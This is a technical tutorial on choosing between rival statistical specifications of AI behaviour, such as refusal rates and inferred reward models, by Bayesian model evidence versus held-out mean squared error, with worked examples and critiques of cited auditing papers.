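# Choosing among rival specifications of AI behaviour: Bayesian model evidence and held-out mean squared error

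## The choice to be made and the two ways of scoring it

Model selection means using data to choose one statistical model from a set of candidates. Auditors and researchers who study AI systems face this choice when they have several rival accounts of how a system behaves, or of the reward it follows. A specification is such an account written as a model that assigns probabilities to what the system does. Two scores are commonly used to compare specifications. The marginal likelihood, also known as the Bayesian evidence, is the probability a specification assigns to the observed data before anyone fits its parameters to them. The held-out mean squared error is the average squared difference between a fitted specification's predictions and outcomes that were not used to fit it. The same specification often comes out best on both scores, but when the scores disagree, the better choice depends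 on what the auditor will use the specification for.

### Two accounts of a refusal log

Refusals are a simple example. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight language models. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures (which control how random the sampling is) and five random seeds. Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the label changed at least once across the 20 runs. One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones.

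Suppose an auditor counts only the refusals and has two accounts of them. Under the fixed rule, the model refuses any harmful request with probability 0.8, close to the overall refusal rates Larsen measured for Llama 3.1 8B (79.3%) and Qwen 2.5 7B (81.3%). Under the adjustable account, each prompt has its own refusal rate, unknown in advance and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the adjustable account has anything to tune, and its rates can be tuned to fit any log.

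On the copyright prompt, the fixed rule gives the recorded sequence of 10 refusals and 10 other responses a probability of 0.8¹⁰ × 0.2¹⁰, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. The adjustable account, averaged over every possible rate, gives it about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is 23 times as high. For a hypothetical prompt that the model refused 16 times out of 20, the fixed rule gives the sequence a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ and the adjustable account gives it 9.8 × 10⁻⁶. The fixed rule's probability is now 4.6 times as high, even though the adjustable account fits equally well at its best rate, 0.8.

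Held-out squared error would hardly separate the two specifications on this imagined prompt, whereas the model evidence gives a modest but real preference. An auditor who updates the adjustable rate on the 20 runs would predict refusal with probability 0.77, compared with the rule's 0.8. If the true rate is 0.8, the expected squared errors on new runs are 0.1607 for the adjustable rate and 0.1600 for the rule.

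### What the candidates describe

Both refusal accounts are descriptive models, which summarise what a system does without explaining why. Larger descriptive models are already in use. HiBayES, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) reviews, fits multilevel binomial and Poisson models to test results, so that related groups of test items inform one another's estimates. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) fitted models of learning to the choices of people and of language models, and compared them by how well they predicted each data point when it was left out. The language-model groups were near-identical copies running under one prompt. The diffuse priors that suited the human group produced unstable estimates for these groups, which suggests that assumptions borrowed from the study of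 people may need changing before they fit machines.

A reward model is a candidate of another sort. It is a function that scores outputs, usually fitted to human preferences and then used to train a policy (the rule, in practice a trained model, by which an AI system chooses its outputs). The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring output $a$ to output $b$ a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

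$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Training a reward model is therefore logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. Because the formula uses only differences, adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, and a raw score is not an absolute measure of value. Strictly speaking, a reward model describes the people or AI judges who supplied the comparisons. The system under audit is involved only later, when someone trains it on the scores.

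An auditor can also infer an AI system's reward function from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by finding the reward function that best explains what the system does. *IR$^3$* (2026) uses it to reconstruct the objective that a language model learned during training from human feedback. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) paired completions from a language model trained to be less toxic with the untrained baseline's completions of the same prompts, and treated the detoxified completion in each pair as preferred. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies as before, with the trained model in place of the human judge. Many different reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, so Bou and colleagues infer a distribution over rewards and use its width to measure how ambiguous the behaviour is.

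### Definitions

Let $M$ be a specification, $\theta$ its parameters and $D$ the data. The prior, $p(\theta \mid M)$, states how plausible each parameter value is before the data arrive. Bou and colleagues, for instance, put a bell curve centred on zero over the weight of every text feature, so that no feature starts out more important than another. The likelihood, $p(D \mid \theta, M)$, is the probability of the data at one particular parameter value. For $k$ refusals in $n$ runs it is $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. The posterior is what the prior becomes once the data have reweighted it:

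$$p(\theta \mid D, M) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta, M)\, p(\theta \mid M)}{p(D \mid M)}$$

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, the average of the likelihood over the prior:

$$p(D \mid M) = \int p(D \mid \theta, M)\, p(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta$$

With a flat prior on the refusal rate, the integral equals $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, the formula used to calculate the figures for the adjustable account. The integral includes the prior, so the prior is part of what the marginal likelihood scores. In *Bayesian Interpolation*, MacKay therefore treats models with the same parameters but different priors as different models.

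The Bayes factor is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods on the same data, and it converts the odds between two specifications before the data into the odds after:

$$\frac{p(M_1 \mid D)}{p(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid M_1)}{p(D \mid M_2)} \times \frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)}$$

Statisticians often express such leads as natural logarithms, in units called nats. Each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The adjustable account's lead on the copyright prompt, a factor of 23, is 3.2 nats. With its rate fixed at the best setting, one half, it would have led by 4.5 nats. The lead is 1.3 nats smaller because the rate had to be learned from the data, and this part of the score is called the Occam factor.

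The prior odds matter more than they may seem to. MacKay borrows an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which is that the data would be exactly what they turned out to be. Its evidence is enormous, but it is one of an immense number of equally arbitrary hypotheses. Each deserves a tiny prior probability, so the posterior probability of the "Sure Thing" is negligible. An auditor who proposes a fixed rule of 0.5 after looking at the copyright log is doing a milder version of the same thing. The rule's evidence is 3.7 times that of the adjustable account, but that lead counts for little if the auditor took the 0.5 from the log.

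Held-out mean squared error needs no prior over specifications, and indeed no probabilities, only predictions $\hat{y}_j$ for $m$ outcomes $y_j$ that played no part in the fitting:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (y_j - \hat{y}_j)^2$$

For yes-or-no outcomes, coded 1 and 0, with probabilities as the predictions, this is the Brier score. The log score of an outcome is $\ln p(y \mid M)$, the logarithm of the probability that the specification gave to what then happened. Its average shortfall against the true process $p^*$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

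$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\big[\ln p^*(y) - \ln q(y)\big]$$

The two ways of scoring thus measure distance from the truth differently. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) gives the avoidable part of the loss as the KL divergence under log scoring, and as the average squared distance between the prediction and the true mean under squared error. If the model's true refusal rate on the copyright request is 0.5, the fixed rule of 0.8 has an avoidable loss of 0.22 nats per run under log scoring and 0.09 under squared error.

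A specification is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true process ($p^* \neq p(\cdot \mid \theta, M)$ for every $\theta$). Both refusal accounts are misspecified. Larsen found that self-harm prompts got the same label in 99% of runs on average and copyright prompts in only 57%, which no single rate for all prompts can reproduce. A separate rate for each prompt is also wrong, because it ignores temperature. Among five runs of Llama 3.1 8B that differed only in their seed, the label changed for 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and for 23.6% at temperature 1. The labels also contain errors, since two judging models agreed on 89.1% of the responses they both labelled. Misspecification is normal in such work, and it can make the model evidence favour one specification far too strongly.

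### Before fitting and after

The marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under a specification as it stood before fitting. Held-out squared error measures how close its predictions come once fitting is over. The difference shows when one breaks the evidence into steps, as Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, do:

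$$\ln p(D \mid M) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(D_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1}, M)$$

Bayesian model evidence counts every data point, including the first few, which the specification has to predict with almost no data to go on. The adjustable account starts by giving refusal a probability of one half, and its poor early predictions lower its score until its estimate of the refusal rate settles. Held-out error leaves out these early predictions.

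Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the evidence is the right measure for testing fixed hypotheses but often the wrong one for choosing the trained model that will predict best. They illustrate the first use with Mercury's orbit. General relativity was compatible with very few orbits other than the one astronomers saw, so its evidence was higher than that of more flexible explanations, such as an undiscovered planet. They illustrate the second with a model whose vague prior narrows quickly as data arrive. Its evidence is low because its early predictions are poor, but once fitted it may predict better than a rival whose prior was moderately good from the start.

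By contrast, the older *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) reported a good correlation between the evidence and performance on new data for learning models well matched to the problem. The result depends mostly on that condition, which specifications of AI behaviour seldom meet. ICLR Blogposts' *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a reply to Lotfi and colleagues, goes further than they do in arguing that the marginal likelihood is rarely the right criterion for model selection. It also shows, in a small regression example, that every criterion it examines, including measures close to cross-validation, can fail to predict performance on new data.

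### Where the two criteria come from

The Bayesian approach began with a problem about induction, which Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) trace in detail in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*. Under the rule of equal probabilities then standard, a general law stayed improbable until someone had examined nearly every case it covered. Between 1919 and 1923, Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys responded by assigning some prior probability to the law itself. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked through the idea numerically in a 1932 paper on the foundations of statistical inference, using an example from plant genetics with the same structure as the refusal log. Two genes on different chromosomes recombine at a rate of exactly 0.5, and two on the same chromosome at some unknown lower rate. Observing 160 recombinations among 400 seedlings lowered the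 probability of the fixed rate from 11/12 to 0.028. Jeffreys developed the approach into a general method in papers published in 1935 and 1936 and a book published in 1939. MacKay applied it to neural networks in the early 1990s, building on work by Stephen Gull and John Skilling.

Cross-validation developed separately. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, dates the practice of fitting on one part of the data and testing on another to Larson in 1931, who observed that people ordinarily use a regression equation on data other than the data it was fitted to. Mosteller and Tukey described the leave-one-out version in 1968, and Stone and Geisser made cross-validation a general method of model selection in the mid-1970s. It needs only a fitting procedure and a loss function, which is why it spread widely and works on candidates that have no likelihood.

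### What the choice is for

An auditor may want to know which mechanism produced the behaviour. Someone deploying the system may care only about what it will do next, and a developer may need a reward to train on. The best candidate can differ depending on the purpose.

Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, show that the true model does not always predict best. They generated time series in which each value depended on the previous ten, then fitted models that used between one and fifteen past values. With 2,000 or 3,000 observations, the true ten-term model predicted best. With 100 or 500 it did not, because estimating ten coefficients from so little data added more error than the extra terms removed. An auditor with a short log has the same problem, so a specification's lower held-out error is weak evidence that it describes the true mechanism. It hardly matters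 for prediction if the winner was only the luckiest of several close competitors, but it matters a great deal for explanation. Arlot and Celisse cite a proof by Yuhong Yang that, in regression, no selection method can both reliably find the true model and achieve the best possible worst-case rate of prediction error.

Using a specification as a reward to optimise is even further removed from what the two scores measure. MacKay separated inference, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses, from decision theory, which chooses actions by their expected loss, and the evidence belongs wholly to inference. Squared error is a loss, but it penalises bad predictions, whereas the developer is concerned with bad policies. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 reward models on picking the one correct response out of four, and also trained policies with some of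 them. The top-scoring reward model did not reliably produce a good policy, and results could fall significantly when the reward model came from a different model lineage than the policy. Bou and colleagues therefore add an optional last stage to their audit, in which they retrain the baseline model on the inferred reward and compare the result with that of training on the true reward.

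## Writing the rival specifications as probability models of the same data

An auditor can compare marginal likelihoods only when every specification assigns probabilities to the same observations. For example, the copyright prompt in Larsen's refusal log produced 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones. The adjustable account predicts only whether each response is a refusal, and it gives the recorded sequence a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose a colleague writes a three-way version, in which every combination of rates for refusals, partial answers and full answers is equally likely in advance. It gives the sequence of three-way labels a probability of 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. The two-way account's probability is about 1,300 times higher, but only because it has less to predict. If the colleague merges the partial and full answers, the three-way version also gives the sequence a probability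 of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷.

The specifications must also condition on the same information, usually the prompts and everything that happened before each response. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) describes such an approach for experiments on people. It divides each candidate into a task model (the situation and its rewards), an agent model (how the participant reaches a decision) and a data model (how the observed action may differ from that decision). The log-likelihood is then the sum of the log probabilities of the observed actions, each conditional on what came before it.

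The data model matters most for rigid accounts of AI behaviour. A rule that a system always refuses requests for malware gives probability zero to a log with a single exception, and no other evidence can make up for that. If the rule allows a 2% error rate to cover random sampling and wrong labels, the exception lowers its log-likelihood by 3.9 nats. Rival specifications should share this allowance, or the comparison will partly test their assumptions about labelling errors.

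### Likelihoods for preferences, actions and ratings

For preferences, the Bradley–Terry model supplies one factor per comparison. If $a_i$ is the preferred output in pair $i$ and $b_i$ the other, the likelihood of $N$ independent comparisons is

$$p(D \mid \theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(\beta\,[r_\theta(a_i) - r_\theta(b_i)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how consistently the judge picks the output with the higher reward. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every reward, so the auditor has to fix either $\beta$ or the scale of the rewards. With $\beta = 1$, the judge picks the higher-reward output in 73% of comparisons when its reward is higher by 1, and in 95% when it is higher by 3.

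How often the judge is inconsistent shows how far apart two rewards are. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited comparisons with this kind of noise narrow down the reward further than error-free comparisons, which show only the order. The result depends on the noise having exactly this form.

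For actions, the usual choice is the Boltzmann model:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^\star(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^\star(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q^\star(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. Better actions are more likely, but every action has some chance of being chosen. When there are only two actions and nothing follows them, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

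A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to calculate the sum, and it had habits before its reward training began. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, therefore start from the untrained baseline $\pi_0$ and assume that training reweighted its responses:

$$\pi_E(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp(R(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

In this version $\beta$ divides the reward, so a larger value means a weaker preference, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. To avoid calculating $Z(x)$, they mix one response from the trained model with four from the baseline and ask which came from the trained model. The baseline probabilities and $Z(x)$ then cancel, leaving a Boltzmann choice among five rewards. The observation is now the position of one response among five, so blind guessing scores −1.61 nats per prompt, compared with −0.69 for two responses.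 An auditor therefore cannot compare the resulting evidence with that of a specification fitted to pairs, or of one that predicts the text itself.

Ratings usually get a Gaussian likelihood, in which each rating $y_i$ equals the predicted reward plus noise with standard deviation $s$:

$$\ln p(D \mid \theta, s) = -\frac{n}{2}\ln(2\pi s^2) - \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - r_\theta(o_i)\big)^2$$

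For a fixed $s$, the best-fitting parameters minimise squared error on the fitted data. But the formula gives a probability density, which depends on the units. If one analyst multiplies five-point ratings by 20 to get a score out of 100, the log-likelihood falls by 3.0 nats per rating even though the fit is equally good. Over 100 ratings, the rescaled specification would appear worse by 300 nats. A similar problem arises when the rival assigns probabilities directly to the five possible ratings. The auditor can make the two comparable by integrating the Gaussian density over an interval around each rating, such as 3.5 to 4.5 for a rating of 4, and extending the intervals for ratings 1 and 5 to include the tails.

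### The Alignment Auditor as a complete specification

The framework of Bou and colleagues contains every part of a specification. The reward is a weighted sum of text features, $r_\theta(o) = \theta^\top \phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ averages a language model's internal representation over the completion $o$. The zero-centred Gaussian prior gives every weight the same variance $\sigma_0^2$, and the likelihood is Bradley–Terry. No exact formula exists for the posterior of this combination, so they approximate it with a separate bell curve $q$ for each weight and adjust the curves to maximise

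$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(D \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

Bou and colleagues use this quantity only to fit the posterior, but it is also a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, or log evidence.

Their main data come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000 text openings. The detoxified model and its baseline each continued an opening for about 20 tokens. Bou and colleagues knew the true objective because a toxicity classifier had supplied the reward in training. For Llama-3.2-1B, the inferred reward picked the trained model's continuation in 75.2% of pairs. When scoring single texts, it ranked a non-toxic text above a toxic one 83% of the time. The figures for the larger Llama-3.1-8B were 77.3% and 92%. On a second task, which rewarded helpfulness, the pairwise accuracies were 72.5% and 72.9%.

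The reported pairwise Brier scores do not fit these accuracies. The trained model's continuation is always the correct answer, so an error means that the reward gave it a probability of one half or less, which adds at least 0.25 to the sum of squared errors. A quarter of the error rate is therefore the lowest possible Brier score, and all four reported scores are below it:

| Task and model | Pairwise accuracy | Reported Brier score | Lowest possible |
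|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.752 | 0.0528 | 0.0619 |
| Toxicity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.773 | 0.0560 | 0.0568 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.725 | 0.0511 | 0.0688 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.729 | 0.0500 | 0.0678 |

The two columns cannot describe the same predictions under the usual definition. Anyone comparing this specification with another on squared error should recalculate the scores first.

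Bou and colleagues also measure how uncertain the inferred reward is for each text. When they added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the variance of the reward separated the altered cases from the clean ones with an area under the curve of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The toxicity classifier's own output scored only 0.55 to 0.58. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and a text's distance from the training data. This correlation is weaker support than it looks, because in a linear model the variance grows almost automatically with the size of the features.

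Their test for conflicting data has a more basic flaw. They split the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure the volume of the posterior after each round, and treat any expansion as a sign of conflict or of a misspecified reward. But with this likelihood the posterior cannot expand. At the best fit, the width $\sigma_j$ of the curve for weight $j$ satisfies

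$$\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{j,\text{old}}^2} + \sum_i \beta^2\, \mathbb{E}_q\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]\,\Delta\phi_{ij}^2$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for pair $i$ and $\Delta\phi_{ij}$ is the difference in feature $j$ between its two texts. No term in the sum can be negative, so every round narrows the posterior, whatever the data. If a curve widens, the optimiser has not finished.

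Contradictory data can narrow the posterior faster than consistent data. Suppose one weight has a standard normal prior, and the two texts in every pair differ by one unit of the feature. All 100 pairs in the first round favour more of the feature, and all 100 in the second favour less. In a Gaussian approximation, the first round puts the weight at 3.4 with a standard deviation of 0.49. The second moves it to −1.4, about ten of those standard deviations away, and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.22. The conflict is obvious from the jump in the centre, or from the very low probability the first round's posterior gives the second round's data.

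The mathematics therefore guarantees the steady contraction that Bou and colleagues report. They also find a log-determinant (the logarithm of the posterior's squared volume, up to a constant) of −897 after five rounds, compared with −196 after a single round. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in parts, so the gap must come from a difference in the amount of data or from the approximation. If the features have the 2,048 dimensions of the model's internal states, the average weight's standard deviation is only about 16% smaller after five rounds than after one.

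### Priors that describe behaviour

A prior on 2,048 unnamed weights is much easier to assess by the behaviour it implies than by inspecting it directly. In a prior predictive check, the auditor draws a set of weights from the prior, calculates the preference probabilities for real pairs of outputs, simulates the judge's choices, and repeats this many times. If the simulated judge behaves in a way that nobody would expect of the real one, the prior needs to change.

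In logistic models, a prior that looks harmless often implies extreme probabilities. *Logistic regression models* (2025) shows a case with a single predictor in which a vague prior put almost all the probability of the outcome near 0 or 1. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that more predictors make the problem worse, because many small contributions add up. Suppose that every feature is normally distributed with variance 1, that the two outputs in a pair are unrelated, and that each weight has a standard normal prior. With $d$ features, the log odds of a preference then have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2d}$. For one feature, only about 1.5% of preferences are more than 99% certain in either direction. The share rises to 28% for 10 features and 94% for 2,048.

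*A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2009) provides a guide to plausible changes in log odds. Adding 5 is enough to turn a 1% chance into an even one, or an even chance into 99%, so changes of 10 should be rare. An auditor who wants the log odds to have a standard deviation of 2 can set $\sigma_0 = 2/\sqrt{2d}$, which is about 0.03 for 2,048 features. Two outputs for the same prompt usually resemble each other, so calculating the spread from actual pairs is better.

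This matters for comparing specifications as well as for fitting them. If a 10-feature reward and a 2,048-feature reward both use $\sigma_0 = 1$, they also imply different assumptions about how decisive the judge is, and the width of the prior directly affects the marginal likelihood. *To select or not to select* (Riha, Lindgren and colleagues, 2026) recommends priors that keep the spread of predictions stable as a model grows. In its simulations, large models with such priors usually predicted new data at least as well as the simpler models that selection would have chosen. When a simpler model does win, the paper suggests checking whether the larger one had a poor prior. An auditor should do that before concluding that a system's objective is simple.

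### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

Some reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour, so more data of the same kind will never distinguish them. In Bradley–Terry comparisons, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged. If the judge only compares responses to the same prompt, the auditor can add a different constant for each prompt, and so cannot tell from such data whether a good response to one prompt received a higher reward than a good response to another. Bou and colleagues can score single texts across prompts only because they assume that the reward depends on the completion alone.

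When an agent takes several steps, more rewards become equivalent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards lead to the same Boltzmann choices exactly when they differ by two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each situation. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it gains an extra $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ and loses $\Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. A coding agent might earn a bonus whenever it reaches a state in which the program compiles, and pay it back on leaving. After discounting, the gain and the loss cancel, so no plan becomes more attractive than another. The other change, S′-redistribution, alters the rewards of particular outcomes but leaves the average for each action alone. An action that earns 10 points half the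 time and nothing otherwise is equivalent to one that always earns 5.

Equivalent rewards give every action the same probability, so they tie on the log score and the Brier score. If two specifications allow the same set of behaviours and differ only in how they write the reward, any Bayes factor between them comes from their priors. The tie holds only in the environment that produced the data. Skalse and Abate show that after even a slight change in the environment's dynamics or the discount factor, rewards that were equivalent can be as different as the paper's distance measure allows. An auditor who needs to know which reward is right should therefore observe the system in a second environment, and Skalse and colleagues similarly suggest combining data from several.

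Squared error between raw reward values is misleading for the same reason. Suppose the true rewards of four responses are 0, 1, 2 and 3. A candidate that assigns them 10, 11, 12 and 13 predicts every preference correctly but has a mean squared error of 100. Another that assigns them 1.6, 1.53, 1.47 and 1.4 reverses the order but has an error of 1.42. Skalse and Abate's remedy is a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison). These remove any potential shaping and S′-redistribution from each reward, rescale it to a standard size and measure the distance between the results. If the distance is small, optimising one reward instead of the other is guaranteed to do little harm, but serious harm is possible if it is large.

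Beigi and colleagues avoid the problem more simply, by comparing rewards through correlations and rankings. Their reconstructed rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.86 to 0.91 and matched them on 84% to 88% of pairwise preferences. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves a correlation unchanged, but adding a different constant for each prompt can change it, so the auditor should subtract each prompt's average first. None of this affects squared error on predicted probabilities or observed ratings, because the outcomes fix the scale.

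### What counts as one observation

All these likelihoods multiply one factor per observation, which is correct only if the observations are independent given the parameters, and repeated samples often are not. Suppose 50 prompts with one response each favour a specification by 2 nats in total, or odds of about 7 to 1. The auditor then collects ten responses per prompt at temperature 0, and the ten are nearly identical. The extra responses add almost no information, but multiplying their factors as if they were independent raises the Bayes factor to about the tenth power, which increases the lead to 20 nats, or odds of nearly 500 million to 1.

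Even a weak correlation between pieces of evidence can lower the Bayes factor. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) works through a political case study with twelve pieces of evidence, nine for one hypothesis and three for its rival. The Bayes factor is 20.67 if the pieces are independent, 13.78 if the correlation between them is 0.02, and 2.21 if it is 0.30.

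Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, $1 + \rho(n-1)$, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models. With ten samples per prompt and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9 between them, it is 9.1, so the ten are worth about 1.1 independent samples. Dividing the log Bayes factor by the design effect gives only a rough correction, because the formula is about the variance of an average. A better solution is to put the dependence into the likelihood. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) does this for groups of related questions, and the same model suits repeated samples of a prompt:

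$$Y_t \sim \mathrm{BetaBin}\big(N_t,\ d\theta,\ d(1-\theta)\big)$$

Here $Y_t$ is the number of refusals in $N_t$ samples of prompt $t$, $\theta$ is the average refusal rate across prompts, and $d$ controls how much the rate varies between prompts. Two samples of the same prompt have a correlation of $1/(1+d)$.

Every candidate needs this allowance, or the comparison may test something other than the intended question. For example, if the model answers a prompt in full, one sample favours the adjustable account over the fixed rule of 0.8 by 0.9 nats. Ten such samples of the same prompt favour it by 13.7 nats, because the adjustable account updates its estimate of the prompt's refusal rate after the first few, while the rule still gives each full answer a probability of 0.2. Most of that lead shows only that samples of one prompt resemble each other, which is little evidence about whether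 the average refusal rate is 0.8.

The same mistake makes a difference in held-out squared error look more certain than it is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that count a group of perfectly correlated scores as one observation, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups instead of single responses. For claims about how a system treats new prompts, the prompt is the natural unit, and 500 prompts sampled once are usually more informative than 50 sampled ten times. Repeated samples suit claims about how much the system's answers to one prompt vary.

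## How the marginal likelihood penalises flexibility, and how to compute it

Once the rival specifications assign probabilities to the same observations, an auditor can calculate the marginal likelihood of each. Suppose a system receives 100 different prompts, once each, and refuses 60 of them. One specification fixes the refusal rate at 0.5, while the other leaves the rate unknown and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely in advance. The comparison depends only on the number of refusals, because counting the possible orders multiplies both probabilities by the same factor.

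A count of 60 has a probability of 0.0108 under the fixed rate and 1/101, or 0.0099, under the unknown rate. These probabilities are almost equal, although a rate of 0.6 fits the data far better than a rate of 0.5, because averaging over all the other rates that the flexible specification allows cancels its advantage in fit.

### Probability spread over many possible outcomes

The probabilities that a specification gives to all possible data sets add up to one, so a specification that allows for many different data sets must give most of them a low probability. The University of Edinburgh's *Bayesian model choice* illustrates this with dice. A program picks a 10-sided die or a million-sided die with equal probability, and rolls a 5. The probability of a 5 is one in ten with the first die and one in a million with the second, so the odds are 100,000 to 1 in favour of the 10-sided die. MacKay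 (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, stresses that this effect needs no prior preference for simplicity.

The refusal counts work the same way. A uniform prior on the rate gives each of the 101 possible counts a probability of 1/101. The fixed rate of 0.5 puts 96% of its probability on the 21 counts from 40 to 60, and gives each of them more than 1/101, so 60 is the highest count that favours the fixed rate. The evidence would have favoured the fixed rate by 8 to 1 if the system had refused 50 prompts, and the unknown rate by 427 to 1 if it had refused 70.

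### Best fit multiplied by the Occam factor

The integral over the parameters leads to the same penalty. When the data determine a parameter fairly well, the likelihood has a single peak, and the area under the peak is roughly its height times its width. A flat prior has a density of one over its own width. Multiplying the two gives

$$p(D \mid M) \approx p(D \mid \hat{\theta}, M) \times \frac{\text{posterior width}}{\text{prior width}}$$

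where $\hat{\theta}$ is the best-fitting value. The fraction on the right is the Occam factor. In the refusal example, the best-fitting rate of 0.6 gives the observed count a probability of 0.0812. Dividing 0.0099 by 0.0812 gives an Occam factor of 0.12. The flexible specification gains 2.0 nats over the fixed rate from its better fit and loses 2.1 nats through the Occam factor.

MacKay suggests thinking of a flexible model as a set of separate submodels, only one of which remains plausible after seeing the data. The Occam factor is then one divided by the number of submodels. One hundred prompts can distinguish about eight refusal rates between 0 and 1, so the flexible specification's prior probability is divided among about eight submodels, and its Occam factor is about 1/8.

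The formula with widths is approximate, but an exact version exists. Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*, rearrange Bayes' theorem to get

$$\ln p(D \mid M) = \ln p(D \mid \hat{\theta}, M) - \ln \frac{p(\hat{\theta} \mid D, M)}{p(\hat{\theta} \mid M)}$$

They call the last term the flexibility of the model. It measures how much the data raised the probability density at the fitted value. The equation holds for a posterior of any shape. At a refusal rate of 0.6, the prior density is 1 and the posterior density is 8.2, so the flexibility is ln 8.2, or 2.1 nats.

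### One prediction at a time

By the chain rule, the evidence is a product of successive predictions, which are easy to calculate for refusals. With a uniform prior, after $k$ refusals in $n$ prompts the probability that the system refuses the next one is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Reordering the responses changes the individual predictions but not their product. If the first three responses are a refusal, another refusal and an answer, their joint probability is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. If the answer comes first, it is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/12.

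This form shows when the flexible specification loses ground. Suppose the system refuses 60% of prompts throughout:

| Prompts | Refusals | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2.3 to 1 for the fixed rate |
| 50 | 30 | 2.1 to 1 for the fixed rate |
| 100 | 60 | 1.1 to 1 for the fixed rate |
| 200 | 120 | 4.9 to 1 for the unknown rate |

The penalty from the poor early predictions soon levels off, while the better estimate gains about 0.02 nats with each further prompt. MacKay uses the same decomposition to contrast the evidence with leave-one-out cross-validation, which averages only the last term over different orderings of the data. The conditional marginal likelihood, which Lotfi and colleagues recommend for predicting performance, omits the early terms.

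### The prior sets the penalty

Suppose the auditor had narrowed the prior on the refusal rate to the range from 0.4 to 0.8. The probability of 60 refusals would rise from 0.0099 to 0.0248, and the flexible specification would lead the fixed rate by 2.3 to 1. With either prior, the flexible specification has the same number of parameters and predicts that the system will refuse the next prompt with probability 0.598; the two predictions agree to four decimal places. The evidence rises because the narrower prior puts no probability on rates below 0.4 or above 0.8, which the data ruled out.

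Widening a prior can lower the evidence without limit. *The prior can generally only be understood* (2017) notes that, for a well-determined parameter of ordinary size, increasing the prior standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 divides the evidence by about ten but barely changes the posterior. If the prior is infinitely wide, the evidence is undefined because, as *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) explains, such a prior is defined only up to an arbitrary constant, which multiplies the evidence.

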